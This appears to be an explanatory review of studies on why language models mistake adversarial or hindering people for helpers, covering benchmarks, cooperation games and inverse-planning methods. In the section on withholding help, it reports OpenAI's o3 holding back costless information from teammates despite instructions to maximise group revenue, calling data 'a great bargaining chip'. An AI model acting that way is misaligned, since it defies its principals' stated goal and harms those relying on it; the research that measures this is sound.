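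Maloo calls the most consistent failure the "cooperative default", in which models handle a situation full of competing interests as if nobody else in it were pursuing their own. On 19 tasks every model scored zero, and the predicted mistake was to treat an adversarial situation as cooperative. In one task, a sales executive presents a 50-page report on a terrible market to argue for a low sales target. He has been beating his target by 14% every quarter, and his bonus depends on beating it. The models negotiated mildly, and none addressed his sudden pessimism. In another, a company pays its developers for finding bugs, and the number found rises by 316%. The models praised the programme without pointing out that 67% of the bugs were found by the same developers who had written the code.

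These 19 cases fit an expectation of good will, but a zero means only that a model failed at least one of five criteria, which may not have been the one about hidden motives. The 19 are also less than a fifth of the 107 tasks that every model failed. Maloo does not say how many tasks in total had a cooperative misreading as their predicted mistake, so the failure rate for such tasks is unknown.

The pass rates for different kinds of task are more informative. They match Maloo's overall totals only if a task counts as passed when at least one of the eight leading models passed it. On that reading, the eight models together solved 25% of the tasks involving an adversarial counterparty, compared with 50% to 75% in each category of more routine professional work, such as financial analysis. The gap is large, but the two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides people's motives.

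A harder problem is that Maloo wrote every task so that the obvious reading would be wrong. The test has no matching case in which the candidate's $210,000 offer is real and doubting it would lose the candidate. A model that expected good will would fail the existing task, but so would one that followed instructions without considering motives. A matching case would help to tell them apart, since a model that expected good will should still become suspicious as signs of bluffing accumulated.

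Most of the people in these tasks are selfish rather than obstructive. The sales executive, for example, wants his bonus and has no particular wish for the company to fail. One task comes closer to hindering. It involves a short seller, an investor who profits if a company's shares fall, who has published an attack on the company. Maloo says that every model drafted a point-by-point rebuttal, which the short seller had prepared for. The models could hardly have missed the hostility, since the attack was public, but they failed to anticipate what a hostile person would do next.

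### The causes that Maloo suggests

Maloo proposes four causes of the cooperative default. The first two, already described, are cooperative training text and later training that rewards agreeable answers. The third is pressure to follow instructions, which may lead a model to draft a requested reply without considering whether replying is wise. The fourth is that several people's hidden incentives are difficult to work out, whatever the model expects of them.

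Maloo tested none of the four causes, but recommends repeating the tasks with a hint that somebody may be acting strategically. Maloo argues that if the hint restored the models' performance, the trouble would lie in recognising the problem rather than in solving it. That result would count against the fourth cause but would not rule out the other three, since a hint could raise a model's prior on bad faith, give it permission to question its instructions, or show it where to look.

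GPT-5.4 passed 21.1% of tasks in its ordinary form but only 12.8% at its "xHigh" setting, which allows it to reason for longer. This is weak evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation, since more thinking should have helped if models missed hidden motives only because they had too little time. But it is a single comparison, and it covers all the tasks, not just the adversarial ones.

Maloo's conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. Maloo describes the cooperative default as an "alignment tax", a drawback of training models to be helpful and safe, and says that current training penalises the sceptical attitude these tasks need. But the study did not compare models before and after that training, so it cannot show that the training is responsible. It also has no human results, so it cannot show that models are more trusting than the professionals whose work they were doing.

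### Withholding help that costs nothing

If training made models generally cooperative, they should at least help one another when told to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this in a setting where a model lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same model worked through 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A copy could ask for a piece, send one or submit a finished task, and it kept any piece it sent. Every copy had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue and cooperate.

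A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed and answering every request. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that total. To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which software made all the requests and the model only decided what to send. In other versions, software answered all the requests and the model only had to ask and submit.

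| | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 did very well when software answered the requests, so it could ask for information and use it. When o3 had to answer them itself, the group achieved little. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were withholding information they could have shared without any disadvantage to themselves.

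The case is strongest for o3. Before acting, each copy wrote private notes, and 39% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting itself first. None of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was no market in the game. When Yadav and colleagues paid the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared, o3's output almost tripled.

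The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld help is weaker. In normal play it answered about 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Its output collapsed only when software made the requests, and in those games it also failed to submit 39% of the tasks it could have completed. It seems more likely that o3-mini was struggling with the number of messages than refusing to help.

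These results rule out a broad version of the argument from later training, in which every assistant becomes cooperative towards everyone. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models *expect* cooperation, because a model can expect a partner to be friendly and still withhold help.

### What a model's own conduct reveals

o3's bargaining might be a sign of distrust, since someone who expects to be cheated has a reason to hold back. In one note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could "retain what I need". But senders kept a copy of whatever they sent, so o3 may have misunderstood the rules rather than distrusted the other players.

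The prisoner's dilemma, a game used to study cooperation, shows why behavior is a poor guide to expectations. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of nine models defected essentially every time in the standard single-round game. Defecting would earn them more whether they expected the other player to cooperate or defect, so their choices don't show what they expected.

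When the game is repeated, a player has a reason to cooperate if it expects the other to respond in kind. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play such games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even in these games, cooperation depends on more than what a model expects of its partner. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth and last, probably because its partners could no longer punish it rather than because it had stopped trusting them. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, and Affonso could not tell whether it valued cooperation for its own sake or had failed to think the game through.

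Claude Opus 4.6, a cooperative player, came first on *KWBench*, where it should have done badly if cooperative players were also credulous about others. Many of the tasks that it passed and GPT-5.4 failed involved hidden incentives or misleading signals. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57% of the time in Affonso's games and passed 13.5% of Maloo's tasks, while GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and passed more tasks. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that a model judges others by its own behaviour.

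Changes in a model's behavior are more revealing than how it behaves overall. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) told models before a repeated game that a questionnaire had shown their partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. Models cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive. Reputation affected GPT-4o much more than Claude 3.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. So even a model that did badly on the social-goal questions in 2024 can act on a warning about its partner's character.

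A researcher could test the first view fairly directly by adding a sentence to the household scene saying that Jessica often sends people to the wrong place for her own amusement. If that raised a model's prior on hindering from 1% to 50%, the probability that she was hindering Kevin should rise from 34% to 98%, and most of the errors should disappear. The researcher would also need scenes with the same warning in which the magazine is in the cabinet, to catch a model that simply repeats the warning. If a model used the warning in the game but still called Jessica helpful when the cabinet was empty, a charitable prior would be a poor explanation, and the error would more likely come from how the model combined the facts of the scene.

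## Second view: hindering takes more steps to infer

A charitable prior cannot explain one of the failures that Shi and colleagues describe. Most models had trouble inferring what a speaker believed even when the question specified that she was hindering. A tendency to assume good will should not put a model at a disadvantage there, because the question has already ruled good will out.

On the second view, hindering is harder to infer because it takes more steps of reasoning. A helper says what she believes, but a hinderer works out what the other person wants and then says something she believes is false. An observer has to undo that reversal to recover what she thought and wanted. A model that is as ready as anyone to infer bad intent could still make a mistake partway through.

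### Counting the steps

Suppose Jessica has told Kevin that the magazine is in the cabinet, and a model has to say where she thought it was. If she was helping, one step is enough: she named the cabinet, so she thought it was there. If she was hindering, the model needs more:

1. She wanted Kevin to fail.
2. To make him fail, she would name a place where she thought the magazine was not.
3. She named the cabinet, so she thought the magazine was somewhere else.

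Hindering also reveals less about what the speaker believes. If the magazine could be in any of five places, a helper's directions show where she thinks it is, while a hinderer's directions rule out only one place and leave four. This is presumably why the example question about Mary asks where she was *least* likely to believe the beer was, although that wording adds another reversal.

The social-goal question is different, because the model already knows what Jessica believed and has to work out what she wanted. A careful answer goes like this:

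1. Kevin wants the magazine, and Jessica knows this because he asked her for it.
2. He opened the cabinet and took nothing, so the magazine was not there.
3. The question says she knew what was in the cabinet, so she knew this too.
4. She named the cabinet anyway, which contradicts what she believed.
5. She could foresee that he would look there and find nothing.
6. So she wanted him to fail.

If the magazine had been in the cabinet, a careful reasoner would have gone through the same six steps and concluded that she was helping, so hindering takes no more steps to infer here. But a model that goes straight from "he asked and she answered" to "she was helping" will be right about every well-informed helper and wrong about every liar. Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanation of the beer scene had this form. For social goals, then, the second view has to be that skipping steps leads a model to the wrong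 answer when someone is hindering but not when someone is helping.

### A change of sign

Ullman and colleagues' formal account seems to count against the idea that hindering is more complicated than helping. In their formula, Jessica's reward is ρ times the reward she expects Kevin to get, minus her own costs, and making ρ negative is enough to turn her from a helper into a hinderer.

Kevin's reward is the value of what he reaches minus a penalty for his effort. A hinderer therefore gains by wasting Kevin's time as well as by keeping him from the magazine.

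To see how little difference the sign makes, suppose the magazine is on the table. Getting it adds 10 to Kevin's utility, and walking to either place subtracts 1. Talking itself subtracts nothing from Jessica's utility.

| What she says | Kevin's reward | Helper's reward (ρ = 0.5) | Hinderer's reward (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On the table" | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| "In the cabinet" | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

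The helper tells the truth and the hinderer lies, but both have to predict what Kevin will do and how well he will fare. Their calculations differ only in the final multiplication. To work out whether Jessica is a helper or a hinderer, an observer has to fill in both columns, whichever she is. A critic of the second view can therefore say that recognising a hinderer takes exactly as much computation as recognising a helper.

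This objection is correct about the model, but the model leaves out what makes Jessica's case hard. In the maze that Ullman and colleagues used, every agent knows where everything is and none of them speaks, so an observer never has to work out what an agent believes or whether its words match its beliefs. When agents can hold false beliefs and talk, the observer has to infer belief and social goal together, and can take an agent's words as its beliefs only if the agent is helping.

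The objection also depends on the observer doing the whole calculation. Ullman and colleagues tested a rival model that used only visual cues. It was slightly better than inverse planning at predicting when people would say that an agent wanted the flower or the tree. But when people judged whether an agent was helping or hindering, its predictions correlated with their judgements at only 0.44, compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. A reasoner that relies on surface cues can therefore infer simple goals well but still do poorly at telling helping from hindering.

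However, the cue model was about equally poor at inferring helping and hindering, because nothing in the maze made helping look like the obvious answer. In a conversation, by contrast, answering a question looks like help. The second view needs a cue like this to explain why models mistake hinderers for helpers more often than the reverse.

### Inverse planning with a language model

If models fail because they skip steps, forcing them to take those steps should help. Shi and colleagues built LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) to do this in three stages.

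First, it establishes what happened. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video, and GPT-4o extracts the actions and speech from the text and combines them with Gemini's list. If the list includes only "grabs some object", GPT-4o uses the conversation to work out which object it was. This raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o also infers where things were at the start. For example, if Alice takes a carrot out of the fridge, the carrot must have been there.

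Second, GPT-4o turns each possible answer into a hypothesis, H, with three parts: what the character believed about the world, what her social goal was, and what she thought the other character wanted. In the example of Kevin's magazine, one hypothesis is that Jessica knew the cabinet was empty, wanted to stop Kevin from finding the magazine, and knew he was looking for it.

Third, LIMP asks how well each hypothesis predicts what the character did and said. The formula, with the notation shortened, is:

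P(H | everything observed) ∝ P(H) × ∏ P(action at step t | H, earlier events) × ∏ P(utterance at step t | H, earlier events)

∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ means the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. To estimate each term, LIMP prompts GPT-4o to label the next action or utterance "Likely" or "Unlikely", given the hypothesis, the starting state and the earlier events. The term is the probability that GPT-4o assigns to "Likely".

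To use invented figures, suppose GPT-4o gives a 5% chance that "the magazine is in the cabinet" is a likely thing for Jessica to say if she knew the cabinet was empty and wanted to help, 90% if she wanted to hinder, and 30% if she was indifferent. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable and her other actions fit them equally well, the probability of hindering is 0.90 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90 + 0.30) = 72%, and the probability of helping is 4%. GPT-4o only has to rate the statement as unlikely from a knowledgeable helper, without naming Jessica's motive.

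The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Shi and colleagues give only overall scores for two of the variants.

| | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answering directly | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o given the true actions | – | – | – | 53.2 |
| LIMP without inverse planning | – | – | – | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o within LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
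| Llama 3.1 8B within LIMP | 35.8 | 23.4 | 37.7 | 33.0 |

Most of the gain came from the third stage, since LIMP scored 21 points lower without it. Better information about the scene did little by itself. Some perception errors remained, and they could still look like misplaced trust. In one scene, Sarah sends Michael to a bathroom cabinet that she knows contains no wine. Gemini wrongly reported that he took wine from it, so LIMP concluded that Sarah was helping.

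LIMP's success is weaker evidence for the second view than it appears, because the method both breaks the inference into steps and keeps GPT-4o from applying a charitable prior. LIMP prompts GPT-4o to judge how likely a remark would be if Jessica wanted to hinder Kevin, but never how likely she was to want that. If GPT-4o's only fault were overestimating how often people mean to help, LIMP would fix that too. A researcher could separate the two explanations by also asking GPT-4o for the prior and using its answer as P(H) in the formula. If LIMP then began to mistake hinderers for helpers, the prior would be the cause.

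Inverse planning also helps when the task involves neither helping nor hindering. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a scenario in which someone chooses a restaurant. The person walks past open Chinese and Mexican restaurants until the Japanese one comes into view, sees that it is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. Inverse planning gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 11.9% when told to reason step by step and 1.2% when asked directly. With two other prompting methods, the model gave a rising probability to a preference for Chinese food, which is what the person ended up eating.

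That mistake resembles the one about Jessica. In both, the model infers the motive that the visible act suggests and misses the fact that changes the act's meaning. This supports the idea that the problem is in reasoning, but it also suggests that the problem isn't specific to hindering. LIMP's gains also suggest this, since they are 24 to 28 points on all three types of question.

### Producing a lie and recognising one

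Shi and colleagues explain LIMP's success by saying that a model can generate a lie from a character's belief and social goal much more easily than it can infer that someone is hindering by lying. If so, a model could correctly predict how a character who wants to hinder would behave, yet be unable to infer that intention from the character's behavior.

They did not test this directly. In LIMP, GPT-4o is given the speaker's belief and goal and rates a remark someone else has already made, rather than writing a lie itself. Its success supports only the narrower claim that judging whether a remark fits a stated motive is easier than finding the motive. Rating is also easier than predicting what a liar will say. A hinderer who thinks the magazine is on the table could name any of four other places, so the true probability of her naming the cabinet might be about a quarter, but GPT-4o can simply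 rate it as likely.

Bortoletto and colleagues' grid test provides some evidence against the stronger claim. GPT-4o had to use an agent's stated attitude to predict what the agent would say, which is supposed to be the easy direction. It still did much worse with obstructive agents when it read the grid as text. Those agents say something useless rather than false, so the test does not settle whether GPT-4o can produce a lie, but it does show that reasoning forwards from an obstructive motive can also be difficult.

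For Llama 3.1 8B, the forward step seems to have failed. Shi and colleagues concluded from its errors that it could not understand the concept of hindering. Breaking a problem into steps doesn't help a model that gets the individual steps wrong. But failing to understand hindering doesn't fully explain Llama's score of 23.4% on social goals, which is well below the 33% expected from guessing. If helping was the correct answer to half the questions, Llama got at most 47% of those right, even if it got every hindering question wrong, so it was poor at recognizing helping too.

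A direct test would have the same model predict speech from intentions and infer intentions from speech, using the same scenes. The researcher would tell one copy of the model where Jessica thinks the magazine is and that she wants Kevin to fail, then have it predict what she says to him. Another copy would infer her intention from the resulting scene. The claim would hold if the first copy reliably had Jessica send Kevin to the wrong place and the second failed to identify her intention.

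### Which step goes missing

A later study by Liao and colleagues gives a better idea of where the reasoning breaks down. They built PIP-ToM on top of an inverse-planning system and removed its two main components in turn. One component, perspective storage, records what each character saw, heard and did. The other, claim-aware calibration, determines what each piece of evidence can show about the mental state in question. For a social goal, it uses Jessica's words together with what she believed and how they would affect Kevin. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the household test, with GPT-4o as the underlying model.

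| | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.67 | 84.33 | 96.67 |
| Without perspective storage | 96.00 | 84.67 | 87.67 |
| Without claim-aware calibration | 86.83 | 67.67 | 86.33 |

Removing the component that links words, belief and effect lowered the social-goal score by almost 17 points, the largest drop in the table. Removing the record of who saw what did not lower it, probably because the social-goal questions already include the fact that the speaker knew what was in the place she named, which leaves little to track. To infer Jessica's goal, the model still has to compare what she knew with what she said.

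Liao and colleagues describe how an error arises without that comparison. Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, contrary to her own information. The system may then store "the carrot is in the fridge" as a fact about the kitchen instead of storing "Mary said that the carrot is in the fridge". Without a record of who said it, the system cannot tell that Mary was lying, so she appears to have helped Michael by giving him accurate directions. This would explain, without any assumption that people are kind, why the errors lean towards helping.

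The ablation is limited because the researchers wrote the missing step into the component themselves. The component multiplies the underlying system's scores by factors they set in advance. A factor above 1 favours an answer, and a factor below 1 counts against it. The factors for the effect of a message range from 0.01 to 1.08, so they can almost eliminate an answer but barely promote one. The drop shows that this step matters to the method, but it is less clear that GPT-4o fails on its own because it lacks the same step.

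In Liao and colleagues' comparison, however, GPT-4o scored 92.0% on social goals when used with PDDL-Mind, a method from a different team. That is higher than the full PIP-ToM and close to the 94.4% that people scored. PDDL-Mind translates a story into a formal record of where everything is and what each character has seen and heard, checks that each change is possible, and then has the model answer. It worked from text alone, so the two methods' scores are not strictly comparable. But the result suggests that GPT-4o can often compare words with beliefs when the relevant facts are laid out clearly.

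A model given a list of events still has to infer the facts. From "Kevin opened the cabinet and closed it again," for example, it has to conclude that the magazine was not inside. GPT-4o gained little from the list of true actions in the 2024 study, and it got only 57% of social-goal questions right with the chronological record of events used in later work. Inferring facts from events may therefore be as much of an obstacle as inferring motives from facts. Questions about helpers also require inferring facts from events, but a model that skips this step usually still answers them correctly.

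*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o by itself and with a structured method, using the same written account of each scene. The method also uses inverse planning, but it automatically selects which mental states to consider. It starts with as few as possible, and if the answer is still too uncertain, it adds others, such as a belief or a goal, or looks further back in the scene. GPT-4o scored 63.55% on the household test by itself and 81.44% with the method. According to the breakdown in Liao and colleagues, the gain was only 3 points on belief questions but 20 on social goals and 31 on belief of goal. GPT-4o could already work out most beliefs from a good account of events, and structured reasoning helped mainly with what people wanted.

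UserHarness, the method of Qian and colleagues, leaves the least reasoning to the model. For each character, it repeatedly works out what is true, what she can observe, what she therefore believes, what she does given her goal, and what that changes. The model helps translate the story into this form and checks the result, but rules do most of the reasoning. With UserHarness, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the household test rose from 42.33% to 95.56%. The rules scored 93.67% without a language model, after the team had refined them on the test's questions but not its answers.

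These scores show that a short list of simple steps is enough to solve the household test, which fits the second view. They provide little evidence about whether a model can carry out the steps. The rule for social goals is also cruder than the reasoning it replaces. It counts directions to the right place as evidence of helping and directions to the wrong place as evidence of hindering. Outside the test, the rule would wrongly classify Jessica as hindering if she had misremembered where the magazine was. It works here because the questions rule out honest mistakes.

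### Telling a model to think step by step

If hindering is hard to infer because it takes several steps, telling a model to work through them should help. It mostly didn't when Shi and colleagues tried this in 2024. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on social goals fell by six percentage points (18 of 300 questions), though the drop could be partly due to chance. Of the eight models, three improved, four got worse and one stayed the same, and the average change was very close to zero.

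A defender of the second view can answer that the phrase does not specify which steps a model should take. Gemini gave several reasons for its answer about the beer but never compared what Jessica said with what she knew, so more reasoning of that kind would not have helped.

More specific instructions have had mixed results. SimToM, which prompts a model to take a character's perspective before answering, got 43.5% on social goals with GPT-4o, about four points better than direct answers. The small gain is consistent with the ablation by Liao and colleagues, in which tracking perspectives did not help with social goals. Qian and colleagues told models to keep a written record of observations, beliefs and goals, which is close to what should help if the second view is right, but GPT-5.4 did worse. Qwen3-8B fell from 44.56% to 13.56%, far below chance, probably because of problems with the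 answer format as well as the reasoning, since the researchers marked any answer they could not read as wrong.

Their instruction to check each answer for contradictions had more varied effects. It lowered GPT-5.4's score but raised GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.33% to 56.00% and Qwen3-8B's from 44.56% to 53.00%. These are overall scores, so they do not show whether the models got better at inferring hindering intentions.

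The contrast between prompting and inverse planning is the more useful result. A prompted model has to choose the steps, carry them out and keep the results consistent. LIMP chooses the steps, queries the model about one at a time and does the arithmetic itself. If the second view is right, GPT-4o had more trouble organising the steps than carrying out each one. Qian and colleagues found a related weakness when they showed models the written steps behind UserHarness's conclusions and let them overrule those conclusions. Accuracy across their five tests fell, and many of the conclusions that the models rejected had been correct.

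Newer models need less of this support. GPT-5.4 scored 84.67% on social goals when it answered directly, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with the full PIP-ToM. Adding PIP-ToM raised GPT-5.4's score only to 89.0%. This is what we would expect under the second view if newer models have become better at organising their own reasoning, but GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for the comparison to show that reasoning explains the higher score.

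### Whether people find hindering harder

If hindering were intrinsically harder to infer, people should find it harder too. On the household test, people got 94.4% of the social-goal questions right. If a third of the 270 answers were on social goals, that is about five mistakes in 90 answers. If hindering was the correct answer to half of those questions, people would have recognised about 89% of hinderers even if all five mistakes were about them. Any gap between helping and hindering is therefore small for people, but they find the test so easy that it can't rule out a gap.

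People sometimes need little evidence to infer hindering, as the maze experiment in Ullman and colleagues shows. In one scene, the large agent passes over both the flower and the tree, so it could want either. It then moves one step and blocks the small agent's path. That single step was strong evidence of hindering for both viewers and the inverse-planning model. Eight frames later, the model based on visual cues still could not distinguish helping from hindering.

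In another scene, the small agent is already at the entrance to the room with the flower when the large agent pushes it one step closer and then leaves for the tree. Viewers read the push as strong evidence of helping. The inverse-planning model did not, because the small agent was so close that a helper would not have needed to push it. This is only one scene, but it suggests that people, like language models, can be too quick to read a helpful-looking act as help, though people seem better at changing their minds when the evidence is against it.

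Ullman and colleagues cite research suggesting that infants as young as six months attribute helping and hindering to simple moving shapes. Hamlin (2013) discusses an account in which infants represent the goals and beliefs of those who need help and those who help or hinder them, and then prefer the helpers. On that account, helpfulness and harmfulness are both types of goal, so an infant could understand hindering without first recognising helping and then reversing it.

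However, a preference for helpers does not show that helpers and hinderers are equally easy to recognise, because an infant who recognised only helpers would also choose the helper. An infant can also see the obstruction when one shape pushes another down a hill, whereas an observer of Jessica has to infer it from a remark that would sound the same if it were sincere.

Failed help may give people more trouble than hindering does. On the household test, they scored lowest on belief-of-goal questions, at 87.1%. In half of those, the correct answer is that someone has a false belief about the other person's goal, as when Sarah moves David's book because she is wrong about where he wants it. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* connects reasoning with leniency towards people who do harm by mistake. For people, the innocent explanation of a bad outcome may take more thought. The models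 of 2024, by contrast, reportedly gave the innocent explanation too readily.

This makes it unlikely that hindering is harder for every kind of reasoner. The second view could still be true of language models, which may lack the habit, acquired early by people, of checking what a speaker says against what that speaker knows. In people, response times would test the view better than accuracy. If people took longer to recognise a lying hinderer than an honest helper, even while getting both right, that would indicate that they need the extra steps too.

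## Third view: the tests exaggerate the gap

The first two views assume that a model answers a question about a hinderer wrongly because it has inferred something wrong about her. It could also have overlooked the word "least" in the question, failed to see what was in the cabinet, or leaned towards the answer "helping" whatever the scene. If these problems affect hindering questions more than helping ones, the measured gap will be larger than the real difference in difficulty.

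### Questions that ask for the least likely answer

Some questions in the household test ask which of three statements is MOST likely, and others ask which is LEAST likely. In belief questions, the wording depends on the speaker's motive. Suppose the options are the coffee table, the kitchen cabinet and the fridge, and Mary has said that the beer is on the coffee table. If she is helping, she thinks the beer is there, so only a MOST question has a single right answer. If she is hindering, her directions rule out only the coffee table, so only a LEAST question has a single right answer.

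With options like these, every helping question has to say MOST and every hindering question has to say LEAST. Shi and colleagues found that models could solve belief questions about helpers but not about hinderers, but the questions probably differed in wording as well as motive. Their example of a question that models get wrong includes the phrase "where does she least likely believe". This weakens the best evidence for the second view, because a model that reasoned correctly about hinderers but sometimes overlooked "least" would fail the same questions.

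The right answer in both cases is the place Mary named. A hindering question requires two reversals, one for her motive and one for "least", and they cancel out. A model that makes only one of them gets the answer wrong, but a model that makes neither and repeats "coffee table" gets it right. Llava 1.6 34B's 93.6% on belief questions may therefore overstate how well it understands hinderers.

Social-goal questions can pair either wording with either motive. The table compares a model that infers motives correctly but overlooks "least" with one that reads the question correctly but answers as if everyone is helping.

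| Speaker's aim | Wording | Right answer | Model that overlooks "least" | Model that thinks everyone is helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | MOST | Helping | Helping | Helping |
| Hindering | MOST | Hindering | Hindering | Helping (wrong) |
| Helping | LEAST | Hindering | Helping (wrong) | Hindering |
| Hindering | LEAST | Helping | Hindering (wrong) | Hindering (wrong) |

Overlooking "least" lowers scores here as much in helping scenes as in hindering ones. It creates a gap only if LEAST questions are more common in hindering scenes, and Shi and colleagues do not report how common they are. Anyone who separates the scores by motive also has to sort the questions by the speaker's actual motive, because the right answer to a LEAST question names a motive she did not have.

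In the last row, both models give the same wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro also gave that answer to the question about Jessica and the beer, but in its explanation it rated helping as most likely, so it handled "least" correctly and misread her intention.

### An audit of wrong answers

Only Liao and colleagues have counted such reversals. They ran PIP-ToM using GPT-4o, both with and without its record of what each character had seen and heard. Across three theory of mind tests, they found 151 questions that only the version with the record answered correctly, and they examined the other version's mistakes by hand.

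In 121 of these cases they could compare the wrong answer with the physical facts of the scene. In six of the 121 (5%), the system chose the option that matched the facts even though the question asked for the least likely one.

The other 30 cases were social-goal questions from the household test. Liao and colleagues treated these separately because nobody can check an intention against an object's location. In 12 of the 30, the wrong answer matched the observed outcome, and all 12 were LEAST questions. For example, Kevin finds nothing, and the system answers that Jessica was trying to prevent him from finding the magazine. It may have overlooked "least", or judged that she was helping and that hindering was therefore least likely. Reversals could explain at most 40% of these errors, and the true share may be much lower.

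The audit provides little evidence about a model that answers directly. PIP-ToM scores each option, and its software picks the highest-scoring option for a MOST question and the lowest-scoring for a LEAST question, so GPT-4o never makes that choice. The audit also leaves out every question that both versions got wrong.

### How current models handle negation

"Least likely" is not strictly a negation, but like a negation it requires the model to reject the answer it would otherwise give. Current models are still bad at this. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the second. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about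 40%.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If the same is true of questions about motives, a model that is very confident Jessica is hindering Kevin may be especially likely to answer "hindering" when asked for the least likely motive. The test would then mark the model wrong in the cases where it had identified hindering most confidently.

Yoon and colleagues used open-ended questions, where the model has to come up with an alternative. Multiple-choice questions may be easier because they supply the alternatives.

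The exact wording of a question can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements containing words like "probably". They switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Average accuracy was 71.0% when the question began "Is it true that" and 58.4% when it began "Is it false that". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" but only 17.5% when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". Part of that drop may come from ambiguity, since "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. "Least likely" doesn't have this ambiguity, so the 12.6-point drop between "true" and "false" is a better guide to how much that phrase might lower scores.

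GPT-5.4's score on the household test limits how often it could have misread "least". Answering directly, it got 31 of the 300 belief questions wrong. If half of the 300 assumed hindering and therefore contained the word LEAST, it misread the word in at most about 21% of those 150, unless a second mistake cancelled out the first. That is well below the rates Yoon and colleagues found, but it could still produce a 21-point gap between helping and hindering.

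A reversed answer doesn't prove that a model failed to understand the question. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models that score poorly on negation still have internal components that process it correctly. Later components favour a simple shortcut and make the answer wrong. When the researchers disabled these later components, accuracy improved greatly.

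### Seeing that the cabinet is empty

A model that fails to detect that the cabinet is empty cannot infer that Jessica lied. The question includes the fact that she knew what was inside, but this doesn't help a model that hasn't identified the contents. It must then rely on its prior, and will answer "helping" if it assigns help even a slightly higher probability than obstruction. This answer happens to be right whenever the speaker is a helper. Poor vision can therefore create a large gap in accuracy between helping and hindering, even in a model with only a slight prior toward helping. A model that detects the empty cabinet would need a far more extreme prior to make the same mistake.

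Gemini 1.5 Pro's error about the carrot may have arisen this way. Its explanation described Mary's information as effective but noted that the video did not show Michael's further search for the carrot. Without information about how the search ended, Gemini had no evidence that Mary's statement was false.

The models also saw only part of the footage. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llava one frame for every two seconds of video, and gave InternVL 2 only eight to ten frames from clips that averaged 36 seconds. Each apartment contained more than 300 objects. A quick look into a cabinet could easily fall between two frames, or the object inside could be too small to identify.

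However, when Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of the characters' true actions, its overall score rose only from 50.6% to 53.2%, or about 23 more correct answers out of 900. If poor vision had been the main problem, the score should have risen far more.

This result has two limitations. It is an overall score, so losses elsewhere could hide a larger improvement on hindering. And a model given a list of actions still has to infer that the cabinet was empty.

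GPT-4o's 17-point rise on social goals in the later study by Liao and colleagues suggests a larger effect. But even if the whole rise came from no longer having to interpret video, it would close only about a third of the distance to the human score. Vision also cannot explain the gap on Bortoletto and colleagues' grid, where GPT-4o did worse with obstructive agents when given the scene as text than as a picture.

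### A lean towards one answer

A model that answers "helping" every time scores 100% on helpers and 0% on hinderers. The gap is 100 points even though hindering is no harder for the model to recognise than helping, since it can't tell the two apart. If it answered "hindering" every time, the gap would be just as large in the other direction.

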